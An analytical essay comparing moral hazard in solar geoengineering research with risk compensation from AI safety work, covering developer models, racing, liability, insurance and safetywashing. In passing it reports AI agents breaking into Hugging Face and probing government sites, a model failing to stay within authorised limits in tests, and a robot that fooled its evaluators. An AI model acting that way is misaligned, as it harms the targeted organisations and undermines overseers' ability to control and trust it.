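If research shows that cooling works well, the country may cut emissions even less, but it also gains a useful technology. *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* argues that nobody will solve the problem of governing solar geoengineering for at least 50 years, so research now would bring the risk long before the benefit. On this view, waiting a few decades would do little harm. This assumes that nobody would use cooling in the meantime, which supporters of research doubt.

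### Research as the cure

In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, which appeared in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker argue that research reduces moral hazard. Their main example is a 1988 proposal by two scientists to add iron to the ocean so that algae would bloom and take in carbon dioxide, some of which would sink with the dead algae. The proposal seemed to offer a complete, if risky, answer to global warming, but critics objected that even harmless experiments would create a moral hazard.

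Researchers then ran more than a dozen field experiments, which cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised worries about side effects. Policymakers lost interest, and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon. In one study, fewer than 10% of the experts who favoured a mix of removal methods wanted to include this one. Bodansky and Parker think that without the experiments, a government might have believed the early claims and tried the method on a large scale in a crisis.

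This is a good example of research reducing hope in a technology. But it doesn't show what happened to emissions cuts during the years of experiments, because Bodansky and Parker judge the result by enthusiasm for the technology. A politician might have delayed a climate law while waiting for the results, as Hamilton fears, and the later disappointment would not have undone that delay.

Bodansky and Parker's other example is Britain. In 2009, the Royal Society gave the government a report that described solar geoengineering in detail and recommended £100 million for geoengineering research. Parliament held an inquiry, and the country funded three research projects. Yet British emissions fell by more than 30% after the report, and in 2019 Britain became the first major economy to make net-zero emissions a legal target. Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done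 if its government had not known about solar geoengineering. The example still counts against any claim that research inevitably disrupts emissions cuts.

They also used Britain as evidence against a slippery slope, because the projects ended in 2014 and nobody had renewed them by 2021. That evidence is weaker now that Britain has started funding research again. The eleven-year gap still counts against a slide towards deployment, but interest no longer appears to have died out.

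Bodansky and Parker also cite experiments that found the inverse effect among the public. Among more recent studies, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report that balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions reductions. Erbach cites an experiment in which almost 2,300 participants did not change their behaviour or stated views on climate policy when they learned about cooling. These results are evidence against the complacency that Cavitte fears, but not against Peeters's argument about vested interests.

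McLaren, replying in the same magazine, accepts that the inverse effect on concern is common in rich Western countries. But he complains that Bodansky and Parker focus on individuals and neglect political effects, even though they admit that some governments might relax.

He also doubts that they can learn as much from research as they hope. A small experiment can show how a chemical behaves in the stratosphere, but not how the monsoon would respond to decades of cooling. Only a long-running global intervention could show that, and it would amount to deployment. Computer models might help, but McLaren says that most leave out technical and political limits and so make cooling look better than it could ever be. He argues that more research of this kind would encourage unrealistic hopes.

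This seriously weakens the comparison with adding iron to the ocean. Researchers could test that method on a patch of sea and measure some of what happened to the carbon. With stratospheric particles, the results that would most reduce enthusiasm, such as failed rains, are the hardest to obtain in advance. Research could still be useful without settling everything. A small experiment could reveal damage to ozone, and modellers could include the political limits that McLaren says they ignore.

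McLaren doesn't want to ban research. He thinks Bodansky and Parker present a false choice between restricting research and expanding it, and he proposes that countries first agree on binding international rules, including a requirement to consult the public. He notes that the Harvard researchers planned their experiment in Sweden without first engaging with the Saami. Bodansky and Parker want to develop policies that link work on cooling to progress on emissions cuts, so the two sides' positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

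They disagree mostly about what should happen before the rules exist. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not even agree to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, according to Erbach. If research has to wait for a binding agreement, McLaren's middle way could delay it for as long as a moratorium would.

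## Risk compensation when AI systems are made safer

An AI developer with better safety techniques may build or release a more capable system than it otherwise would, just as a driver with better brakes may take corners faster. The extra capability then brings back some of the danger that the techniques removed. The comparison with drivers fits AI developers better than it fits the public in the solar geoengineering debate, because a developer largely determines how dangerous its own systems are.

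The economist Philip Trammell offered a tentative example in 2024. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the system more reliable, so Trammell thought it might have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models. He distinguished this effect from the complaint that the technique itself helps developers build more capable systems.

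GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows why the example is plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI trained the model first to be helpful and then to be harmless. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reports that when a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the version trained only to be helpful suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version. If the company would have held GPT-4 back without the harmlessness training, that training made the release possible. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have released instead.

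### One developer's choice

Trammell's model has a single developer, which decides how capable a system to deploy after other people have done the safety work. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. If *C* is its capability and *S* is the amount of safety work, the chance of survival is:

survival = e^(−*C*/*S*)

Zero capability here means the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so a developer that chooses zero may still have something to sell. If all goes well, the developer's payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it places on a world without the risky system. A catastrophe counts as zero. The developer therefore maximises:

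expected payoff = (*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

A small increase in capability raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer stops when the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at zero if that is negative. With *k* = 1, it makes these choices:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff |
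|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

When other people quadruple their safety work, the probability of survival falls from 1 to less than one half. The developer has made no mistake, since its expected payoff rises at each step.

If capability had stayed at 1 when safety work rose from 2 to 4, survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. Doubling capability to 2 would have fully offset that gain, returning survival to 0.61. Capability instead triples to 3, so the offset is more than full and survival falls below 0.61.

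The developer goes this far because *k* is positive. At the developer's best choice of capability, *C* + *k* equals *S*, so doubling the safety work doubles *C* + *k*. Since *k* stays the same, capability has to more than double. If *k* were zero, meaning the developer thought a world without the system was as bad as the catastrophe, capability would exactly double, and survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. Safety work improves survival only if the developer thinks a world without the system is even worse than the catastrophe.

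A developer with something to lose is the one that holds back when the danger is great, and safety work gives it a reason to go ahead. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes.

He also compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may buy more of them and fewer potatoes. In the model, safety work means that each unit of capability reduces the developer's chance of survival by less. The developer then chooses more capability and ends up with a lower chance of survival than it would have without the safety work.

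### Which assumptions drive the result

The most important assumption is that the developer can always gain by adding capability. Suppose instead that capability above 3 isn't worth having, perhaps because it would cost too much to build. Once safety work passes 4, the developer stops adding capability, and all further safety work makes the world safer. With 8 units of safety work, survival recovers to 0.69. Without the cap, the developer would choose a capability of 7 and survival would be 0.42.

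So the chance of survival first falls as safety work increases, then rises. It takes 6 units to get back to the 0.61 that 2 units gave, and no finite amount makes survival certain again. Aviation seems to have followed a similar path. Once planes were safe enough to attract passengers, making them safer reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because flying more recklessly would have saved only a little time and money.

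Trammell places heroin at the other end of the curve. People avoid it largely because it is so dangerous, and it currently kills fewer people than alcohol does. If chemists made it exactly as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually become more popular than alcohol and kill more people.

Compensation can also take time. If the developer has already settled on a capability of 1 and outsiders then raise safety work from 2 to 4, the probability of survival is 0.78 until the developer can build something more capable. In practice, developers and safety researchers keep responding to each other, so a safety gain may last for months or years before developers offset it with more capable systems. This delay is good for safety but makes compensation harder to detect. A researcher who sees no rush of new releases in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about the paper's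 long-run effect. Trammell also leaves out the developer's own safety work, which outside research might displace.

The exact formula for survival matters less. If the chance of survival were 1 − (*C*/*S*)², a developer with a *k* of zero would keep it at two-thirds however much safety work was done. But it matters whether safety work helps more with highly capable systems or with moderate ones. Suppose the developer must choose between a moderate system with a capability of 1 and an advanced one with a capability of 3. With *k* = 1 and 2 units of safety work, the moderate system has a 0.61 chance of survival and an expected payoff of 1.21, while the advanced one has a 0.22 chance and an expected payoff of 0.89, so the developer picks the moderate system.

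Suppose researchers raise the moderate system's chance of survival to 0.9 and leave the advanced one as it was. The developer stays with the moderate system, and the world's chance of survival rises by the full amount. If the researchers also raise the advanced system's chance to 0.5, its expected payoff becomes 2, against 1.8 for the moderate one. The developer switches, and the chance of survival drops to 0.5. Trammell therefore suggests that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer work that greatly improves the safety of the system a developer was going to release anyway, without doing the same for a riskier one it was holding back. He acknowledges other reasons to work on the most capable systems.

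The developer in these examples also judges the risk correctly. If it had 2 units of safety work but believed it had 4, it would choose a capability of 3, and survival would be 0.22 instead of 0.61. Guest and colleagues call this kind of error a false sense of security. One of their examples is a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded.

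Testing how dangerous a system is can therefore have a different effect from making it safer. If a test revealed the developer's error, the developer would cut capability from 3 to 1, which would raise survival back to 0.61 with the same amount of safety work. Much AI safety work consists of such tests. They could still encourage a developer to take more risk if they showed that a system was safer than the developer had feared, but the developer would then be acting on better information.

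### The dangerous valley

Trammell's developer values a world without its system at 1, but the rest of society may have much more to lose. Suppose everyone together gains as much as the developer from a successful system but values a world without it at 5. Society's expected payoff is then (*C* + 5) multiplied by the chance of survival. With 1 unit of safety work, the developer holds back and society gets 5. With 2 units, the developer deploys and society's payoff falls to 3.64. With 4 units, the payoff is still only 3.78. With 8 units and capability capped at 3, it reaches 5.50, more than the 5 society gets when the developer holds back.

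Guest and colleagues call the low stretch in the middle a "dangerous valley". They explain it in terms of how well a system is aligned, meaning how far it acts as its developer intended. A very badly aligned system is too dangerous for even a selfish developer to release, and probably not much use. A very well aligned one is mostly safe to release, unless the developer has bad intentions. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from but too dangerous for everyone else. In the example above, the valley runs from 1 unit of safety work to about 6.4.

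The cause is an externality, since the developer takes most of the profit and others bear most of the risk. Guest and colleagues note that a developer's greater willingness to accept the remaining risk is risk compensation. The externality makes this compensation harmful to society even when it suits the developer. Society would agree with the developer's decision to release a system with a capability of 3 if there were 8 units of safety work, but would want the developer to wait if there were only 4.

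They therefore want governments to deal with the externality and do not want researchers to stop. A regulator could require a licence for risky systems and refuse it while a system was in the valley. Developers could promise to share any enormous profits, which would reduce the private reward for risking everyone's safety. Governments could also limit access to the largest computing clusters, and companies could guard their models better against theft, so that fewer people could release a dangerous system. In the example, if a licence kept capability at 1, increasing safety work from 2 to 4 would raise survival to 0.78, because the developer could not respond by increasing capability.

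Better safety techniques can have the same effect on a regulator as on a developer if they persuade it to approve a system it would otherwise have refused. Guest and colleagues add that training a very capable system may itself be dangerous, so the problem can arise before anyone decides whether to release it. They still expect that institutions acting in the public interest can manage these problems well enough to make their support for alignment work highly beneficial.

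### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety gain to increase capability. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which each company trades safety against performance. A discovery that makes any level of performance safer also lets companies aim for higher performance without taking more risk than before. A company that uses the discovery only to become safer may lose to a rival that uses it to improve performance. In some cases this competition cancels the whole safety gain.

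The exception occurs at a "performance boundary", beyond which better performance is prohibitively expensive, similar to the cap on capability in Trammell's model. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary. If so, they have no slower, safer plan to abandon, and a safety discovery makes their systems safer. Companies that care somewhat more about safety can still abandon such a plan, so a small discovery may not make their systems safer. Only a discovery large enough to take them to the boundary is sure to help.

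Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety discovery would increase total risk. That outcome requires the discovery to help at every level of performance, and it depends on a particular formula for who wins the race. Trammell thinks people should sometimes expect this, when a developer is holding back a lot and values a world without the system. But he too expects compensation usually to be partial, if only because developers take time to respond.

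*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents another model, in which computing power becomes cheaper. Rival developers divide it between performance and safety, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. Suppose each developer uses four times as much computing power for each purpose, which doubles its performance. In one version of the paper's formula, the extra computing power for safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by four, so odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2 to 1. If either of two identical developers could cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one falls from 64% to 44%.

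In that example, each developer spends four times as much on safety but becomes more dangerous. So if capability has also grown, higher safety spending is poor evidence that risk has fallen. But the change began with cheaper computing power, which helps with capability as much as with safety. Safety research by outside groups would make each unit of safety spending more productive, and its effect could be quite different.

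Competition can also push developers further than any of them wants to go. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and may go further if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds more restraint in some races between countries. A country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as that country is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile.

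*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were losing, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. These findings concern competition, and the experiment did not test for risk compensation. To do that, the researchers would have had to make development safer for some participants and compare their choices with everyone else's.

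Competition increases the reward for turning safety into capability. But if it is fierce enough, developers are already going as fast as they can and cannot respond to a safety gain by going faster. Risk compensation is therefore likely to be greatest when competition is moderate and developers are restrained but would like to be less so.

Safety work can also make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies and a safety threshold that rises steadily as research advances. There is no risk of disaster while both companies stay at or below the threshold, and some risk once either goes above it. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced at full speed, and the threshold rises at half that speed. Keeping pace with the threshold then means giving up 5 percentage points of growth. If crossing it brings a constant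 yearly risk of disaster, both companies do better by keeping pace together than by racing together when that risk is above 5%. If research raises the threshold at 80% of full speed, they give up only 2 points, and keeping pace together is better for both when the yearly risk is above 2%.

Each company may still fear that the other will race. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes keeping pace easier to sustain as an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither company can do better by changing only its own behavior. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Secrecy makes the problem worse because a company can build a lead before its rival notices.

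When the companies do keep pace, they turn every safety gain into capability, but there is still no risk because systems at the threshold are safe. This result depends on a clear threshold that both companies can see, and nobody has yet found one for real AI systems. Even so, the result shows that a developer can respond to safety work by building a more capable system without leaving anyone worse off.

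### Whether developers are now holding back

In 2024, Trammell judged that safety concerns were hardly restraining developers, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. Developers were already close to the most capable systems worth releasing, so safety work could do little to make them less cautious. He expected this to change if a future system offered enormous benefits but carried large risks.

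By autumn 2026 there was more evidence of restraint. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on training meant to prepare its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it paused the training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

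Trammell's judgement is therefore out of date for at least one leading developer. OpenAI wanted to release a more capable model but held it back because of what the safety tests found, so better safety techniques could now change what it releases. Some of its reasons may have been commercial, since customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in would have been expensive. But a developer in Trammell's model also holds back out of self-interest, so mixed motives don't matter much here.

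None of these events shows risk compensation, which is a response to greater safety, whereas a pause is a response to danger. The promise to resume training once there are more safeguards comes closer, because it makes further training depend on safety work, but it does not show how much of the safety gain OpenAI would give up. Suppose the company finds a way to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its limits and then releases it. That outcome is riskier than never releasing the model but safer than releasing it in October as planned. A critic who blames the safety work for the release needs to show that OpenAI would have kept waiting without it.

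A developer's release rules could show whether it would offset safety advances by releasing more capable systems. If it releases the most capable system it can with no more than a 1% chance of disaster, every safety advance lets it release something more capable, and the risk stays at 1%. The offset is full until the developer has nothing more capable to release. If it instead limits capability and keeps the same limit when safety techniques improve, there is no offset. If developers published such rules before a safety advance and recorded any later changes, researchers would have something to measure.

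Many developers may also be less restrained than OpenAI was that autumn. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other leaders of American AI companies supported him. Their support suggests they thought the industry was moving too fast, but each company could still expect a rival to press ahead if it slowed down alone. A company that keeps racing for that reason has little caution to give up when safety improves, so most of the benefit of safety work would remain. If the companies agree to slow down, they will have more caution to give up, and it will matter more whether the agreement lets them speed up each time safety improves.

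## Insurance, substitution and politics in objections to AI safety work

Insurance moral hazard requires that losses fall on someone else, and that they cannot see the conduct that puts them at risk. This describes AI developers better than it describes most of the people who might rely on solar geoengineering. If a company's system helped someone shut down a power grid, the damage could exceed everything the company owned, and most of the victims would not be its customers. The company also knows far more than outsiders about how carefully it tested the system. But safety research causes neither condition, and liability law has far more influence on whether developers face this moral hazard.

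### Who pays for a disaster

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to compensate its victims. Bankruptcy then limits what it can lose, much as insurance would. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and safeguards costing $300 million would halve that chance. The safeguards are worth installing because they would prevent $500 million of expected damage. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the safeguards reduce its own expected losses by just $100 million and it leaves them out. It would install them only if it stood to lose at least $60 billion.

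Safety research would help here. If outside researchers found a way to provide the same safeguards for $80 million, the company would install them, even though it could still lose only $20 billion.

A company may also take less care because it expects the government to rescue it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard". The rescue could be a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims or generous government contracts afterwards. Trout thinks the hazard is growing because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security. Developers have less reason to count on help if they expect a disaster to bring harsh regulation instead.

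Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He judged that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon could pay that much and that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could probably pay that much now, though a much larger disaster could still bankrupt it.

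Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that limited assets were a smaller problem than founders' overconfidence and the race for customers. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance normally makes customers less careful, but an insurer can also inspect them, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when these measures reduce harm by more than the cover increases it. Through its premium, a judgment-proof company pays in advance for losses it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Such a company has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, so Trout wants governments to require it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did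 not fund his research.

Insurers can do this only if they can see what their customers are doing. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot tell which models businesses are running, for what purposes, or whether the controls businesses claim to have exist. Many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage instead. State regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

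Inspection can also go wrong. Trout cites research on how cyber insurers reduced their customers' liability by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information. That makes lawsuits less likely to succeed but does nothing to prevent future break-ins.

AI developers currently have too little catastrophe insurance for it to make them careless. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has about $300 million in cover, and Trout expects existing policies to exclude failures of critical infrastructure. Moral hazard comes mainly from developers' limited assets, their hopes of rescue, and any backstop governments create next.

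### Borrowing from nuclear power

Several proposals for that backstop copy the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build reactors. Under the act, each operator carries private insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer of coverage after a major accident, and the federal government backs both. It also caps the industry's liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI.

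Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar scheme for AI developers. They would have to carry insurance, and their liability for catastrophes would be strict (it would apply even if nobody could prove negligence), exclusive (nobody else would be liable) and capped. CSIS describes a version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions and federal money above that. It wants Congress to prepare the scheme but wait for better data on losses. It also relays a warning that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard.

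Layers could create the same problem for AI if nobody checked developers' conduct. Suppose each of ten developers bears the first $500 million of damage from its own accidents, all ten share a $20 billion pool equally, and the law exempts them from anything more. A developer that causes a disaster then pays $2.5 billion. The safeguards in the earlier example would save it $12.5 million, compared with $100 million when it had $20 billion of its own at stake. But its nine rivals would each lose $2 billion, so they would have good reason to watch it.

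Nuclear operators began to police each other only after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, although they were already insured and had shared the second layer of cover since 1975. They then set up a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, and a body to inspect one another's plants. The inspections now affect premiums. Trout wants AI developers to form a mutual before they have a comparable accident.

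Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, would also make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove what went on inside a company, which would address much of the problem of hidden conduct, but a company still could not pay more than it has. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Investors would lose their money if a specified disaster happened, so they would demand higher interest from developers they thought careless. Both insurance and bonds would need a clear trigger for payment, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

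### When safety documents shift the losses

Safety work can contribute to insurance moral hazard if the law protects developers from lawsuits in return for it. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would do this (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). According to the news site PPC Land, the bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

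Ordinary carelessness doesn't amount to recklessness, so a company could publish both documents, test its model carelessly and leave the victims with the losses. The conditions might lead some companies to publish more, but they would also remove a reason to test well.

California's SB 813 raised a similar question. As introduced, the bill would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version the governor signed in September 2026 sets up voluntary assessments by independent organisations, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. Such assessments reduce moral hazard if they help insurers and courts see what a developer has done, but increase it if passing one frees the developer from paying for harm its systems cause.

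### When safety work replaces other precautions

Outside safety work could also replace a developer's own. Suppose a company would have employed 20 safety researchers, and outside groups then do the work of another 10. If the company responds by cutting its team to 14, the total is 24 instead of 30. The outside work has still added the equivalent of 4 researchers, but the other 6 have only saved the company money.

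The size of this effect depends on what the company would have done anyway. AI models sometimes state false claims as fact, which puts customers off, so Trout expects developers to spend heavily on fixing the problem. Outside research on it is likely to replace some of that spending. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, so developers have less reason to pay for it, and outside research has less spending to replace.

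Trout supports this with press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and with a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Neither measures what companies spend, and both predate OpenAI's 2026 pauses. He also argues that companies are likely to neglect safety research because rivals can often use a discovery that one company paid for, which tempts each to wait for the others. A company that leaves the work to outside researchers is similarly relying on others to do it.

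Safety work can also replace restraint. Suppose releasing a model would bring a company $10 billion but carry a 5% chance of a $300 billion disaster. The expected damage is $15 billion, so the company ought to hold the model back. If safety work lowers the chance to 2%, the expected damage falls to $6 billion, and release has a net value of $4 billion. The safety work has then raised the chance of disaster from zero to 2%, yet a planner who counted everyone's losses would approve the release.

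A critic who objects to this release therefore needs more than the drop in restraint:

- **Error.** If the true chance is 4%, the expected damage is $12 billion and release is a mistake.
- **Harm to third parties.** Even at 2%, people who gain nothing from the model may bear most of the damage. The company could be made to pay through liability or a tax, but until it is, they have a fair complaint.
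- **A different baseline.** The critic may think the company should wait in any case, perhaps to give governments time to write rules, or because nobody should gamble with strangers' lives for profit.

The last of these is most persuasive when the disaster would be irreversible, since no average gain compensates people who are dead.

Weak liability complicates the objection. A company that could lose only $20 billion would expect to lose $1 billion by releasing the model at a 5% risk, so it would have released the model before the safety work was done. In this case, the safety work displaces no restraint and makes the release less dangerous.

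### The argument for advocacy

A different objection does not require any developer to relax. *P(doom)* is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity, and *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay from 2026, argues that research can raise it by handicapping the careful. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve their systems faster than companies with less capable AI.
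2. Cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause human extinction.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the standards that safety researchers recommend than reckless companies will.

Under these premises, each new safety standard slows cautious companies but not reckless ones. Investors and better AI research tools then widen the gap, until the cautious companies hardly matter. Weaker safety research would keep the cautious companies close enough to compete for the lead. Strong research with strong enforcement would be best, because every company would have to meet the standards.

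Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a cautious company leads and 20% if a reckless one does, and the cautious company has a 40% chance of leading. The overall risk is 14%. If new standards cut the cautious company's risk to 2% but also cut its chance of leading to 10%, the overall risk rises to 18.2%. The argument therefore requires a large enough fall in the cautious company's chance of leading. If that chance had stayed above a third, the standards would have reduced the overall risk.

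The essay raises several objections to its own argument, including that reckless companies might adopt some of the research. In its example, limited adoption would be enough to lower the overall risk. If the reckless company's risk fell from 20% to 15%, the overall risk would be 13.7%, slightly lower than before. The essay replies that financial pressure makes adoption less likely. That is plausible for long tests that delay a release, but less plausible for methods that also make a product more reliable, since even a reckless company would want to sell a reliable product.

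Caution might also slow AI development less than the second premise assumes, and the essay considers that premise perhaps its weakest. Researchers could make safety tests cheaper, businesses worried about leaked data might prefer careful suppliers, and careless companies might lose more time to accidents. OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke into Hugging Face show that a safety failure can interrupt training. The essay answers that a dangerous system might hide its faults until it is too late, and that the kind of safety that businesses pay for may have little to do with extinction.

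The essay's example of a company that has suffered for its caution is Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Department of Defense. But the essay accepts that the leading companies have similar capabilities, and in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index that Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. One company's position in one month is weak evidence of what would happen if standards became much more expensive.

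The scenarios also leave out the case of strong policy and weak research. Regulators need tests and standards to enforce, and researchers have to develop them, so cutting research to pay for advocacy could leave a new regulator with little to enforce. The essay favors expanding advocacy without cutting research budgets.

The objection's main mechanism is competition between companies, which is not one of the four senses of moral hazard. Political crowding-out applies only if research takes money or people away from advocacy. One commenter thought it does, because the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, attracts technical people who may underrate policy. Evidence on budgets and careers could test that claim.

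### Safety-washing

Safety work could weaken regulation more directly if companies used it to persuade lawmakers that the problem was under control. The Illinois bill is close to an example of this, because it offers weaker liability in return for published safety documents. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that a developer will back such an exchange, but it doesn't show that any lawmaker gave up a stricter law because of it.

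Safety-washing means presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined common tests into a general capability score and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks followed it closely, so a company could train a larger model, do no extra safety work and still report better safety results.

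Such a benchmark may still be valuable, because a model that gives fewer false answers is safer for some purposes. But a rising score is poor evidence that safety work is keeping up with danger, since the same increase in capability may make the model more dangerous in other ways. The study describes the benchmarks and models of its time and did not test whether anyone was misled. To show political crowding-out, a researcher would need to find a regulator or lawmaker who relaxed because of results like these.

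### Where the comparison with cooling breaks down

Solar geoengineering masks warming but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, whereas successful safety work could remove the hazard itself. If researchers found a way to train a system that reliably did what its developers intended, nobody would have to keep counteracting a dangerous tendency in it. People could still misuse such a system, but there would be nothing like termination shock.

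Safeguards around an unsafe system are closer to cooling. Monitoring the system, filtering its outputs or restricting its internet access leaves its dangerous tendencies in place. Suppose a system would do 100 units of damage without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 95% of it. If the developer then relies on them to run a system that could do 300 units, the damage is 15 units instead of 5 while the safeguards work, and 300 instead of 100 if they fail. As with cooling, the potential shock from losing the protection grows while the protection is working.

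Emissions cuts and cooling are also separate activities, since a government can close a coal plant without putting particles in the stratosphere. Safety work is often part of building the product. An AI developer that trains a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it is hard to say how much of the budget is for safety or whether safety work has displaced anything. Because of this overlap, critics also complain that safety work directly helps companies build more powerful systems, which can be true even if it makes nobody less careful. This complaint has no real counterpart in the climate debate.

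In AI, the nearest equivalent to cutting emissions is restraint, such as delaying a release, limiting capability or accepting regulation. Critics of solar geoengineering can compare a country's emissions with its published target, but AI developers share no such target, so any baseline for measuring a loss of restraint is harder to defend.

One concern from the climate debate, about relying on future solutions, applies well to AI. Modellers count on future carbon removal, which lets governments delay emissions cuts. Trout thinks AI companies' attitude is mostly that they will deal with catastrophic risks when they get there. A developer that builds more dangerous systems because it expects researchers to make them safe later is relying on protection that may never arrive.

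### The four senses in both debates

| Sense | Solar geoengineering | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance moral hazard | Fits poorly when one society both emits and cools. Fits best when a government pays for cooling and its citizens emit more. | Fits developers that escape losses through bankruptcy, liability caps or rescue. Safety work contributes only if it earns them such protection. |
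| Risk compensation | Individuals have almost no self-interested reason to cut emissions, so any effect must work through feelings and political support. The evidence is mixed. | Plausible when a developer is holding back for safety reasons. The offset is usually partial, but models show how it could exceed the gain. |
| Rational substitution | Economic models predict smaller emissions cuts, which can leave people better off. Laboratory groups often do not behave this way. | Outside work may replace a developer's own or justify less restraint. A critic must show error, harm to third parties or a different baseline. |
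| Political crowding-out | The commonest charge among the critics examined. People do use cooling to argue against regulation, but its effect on emissions cuts is unknown. | Research may draw money from advocacy, and safety documents or test results may help to weaken laws. The size of either effect is unknown. |
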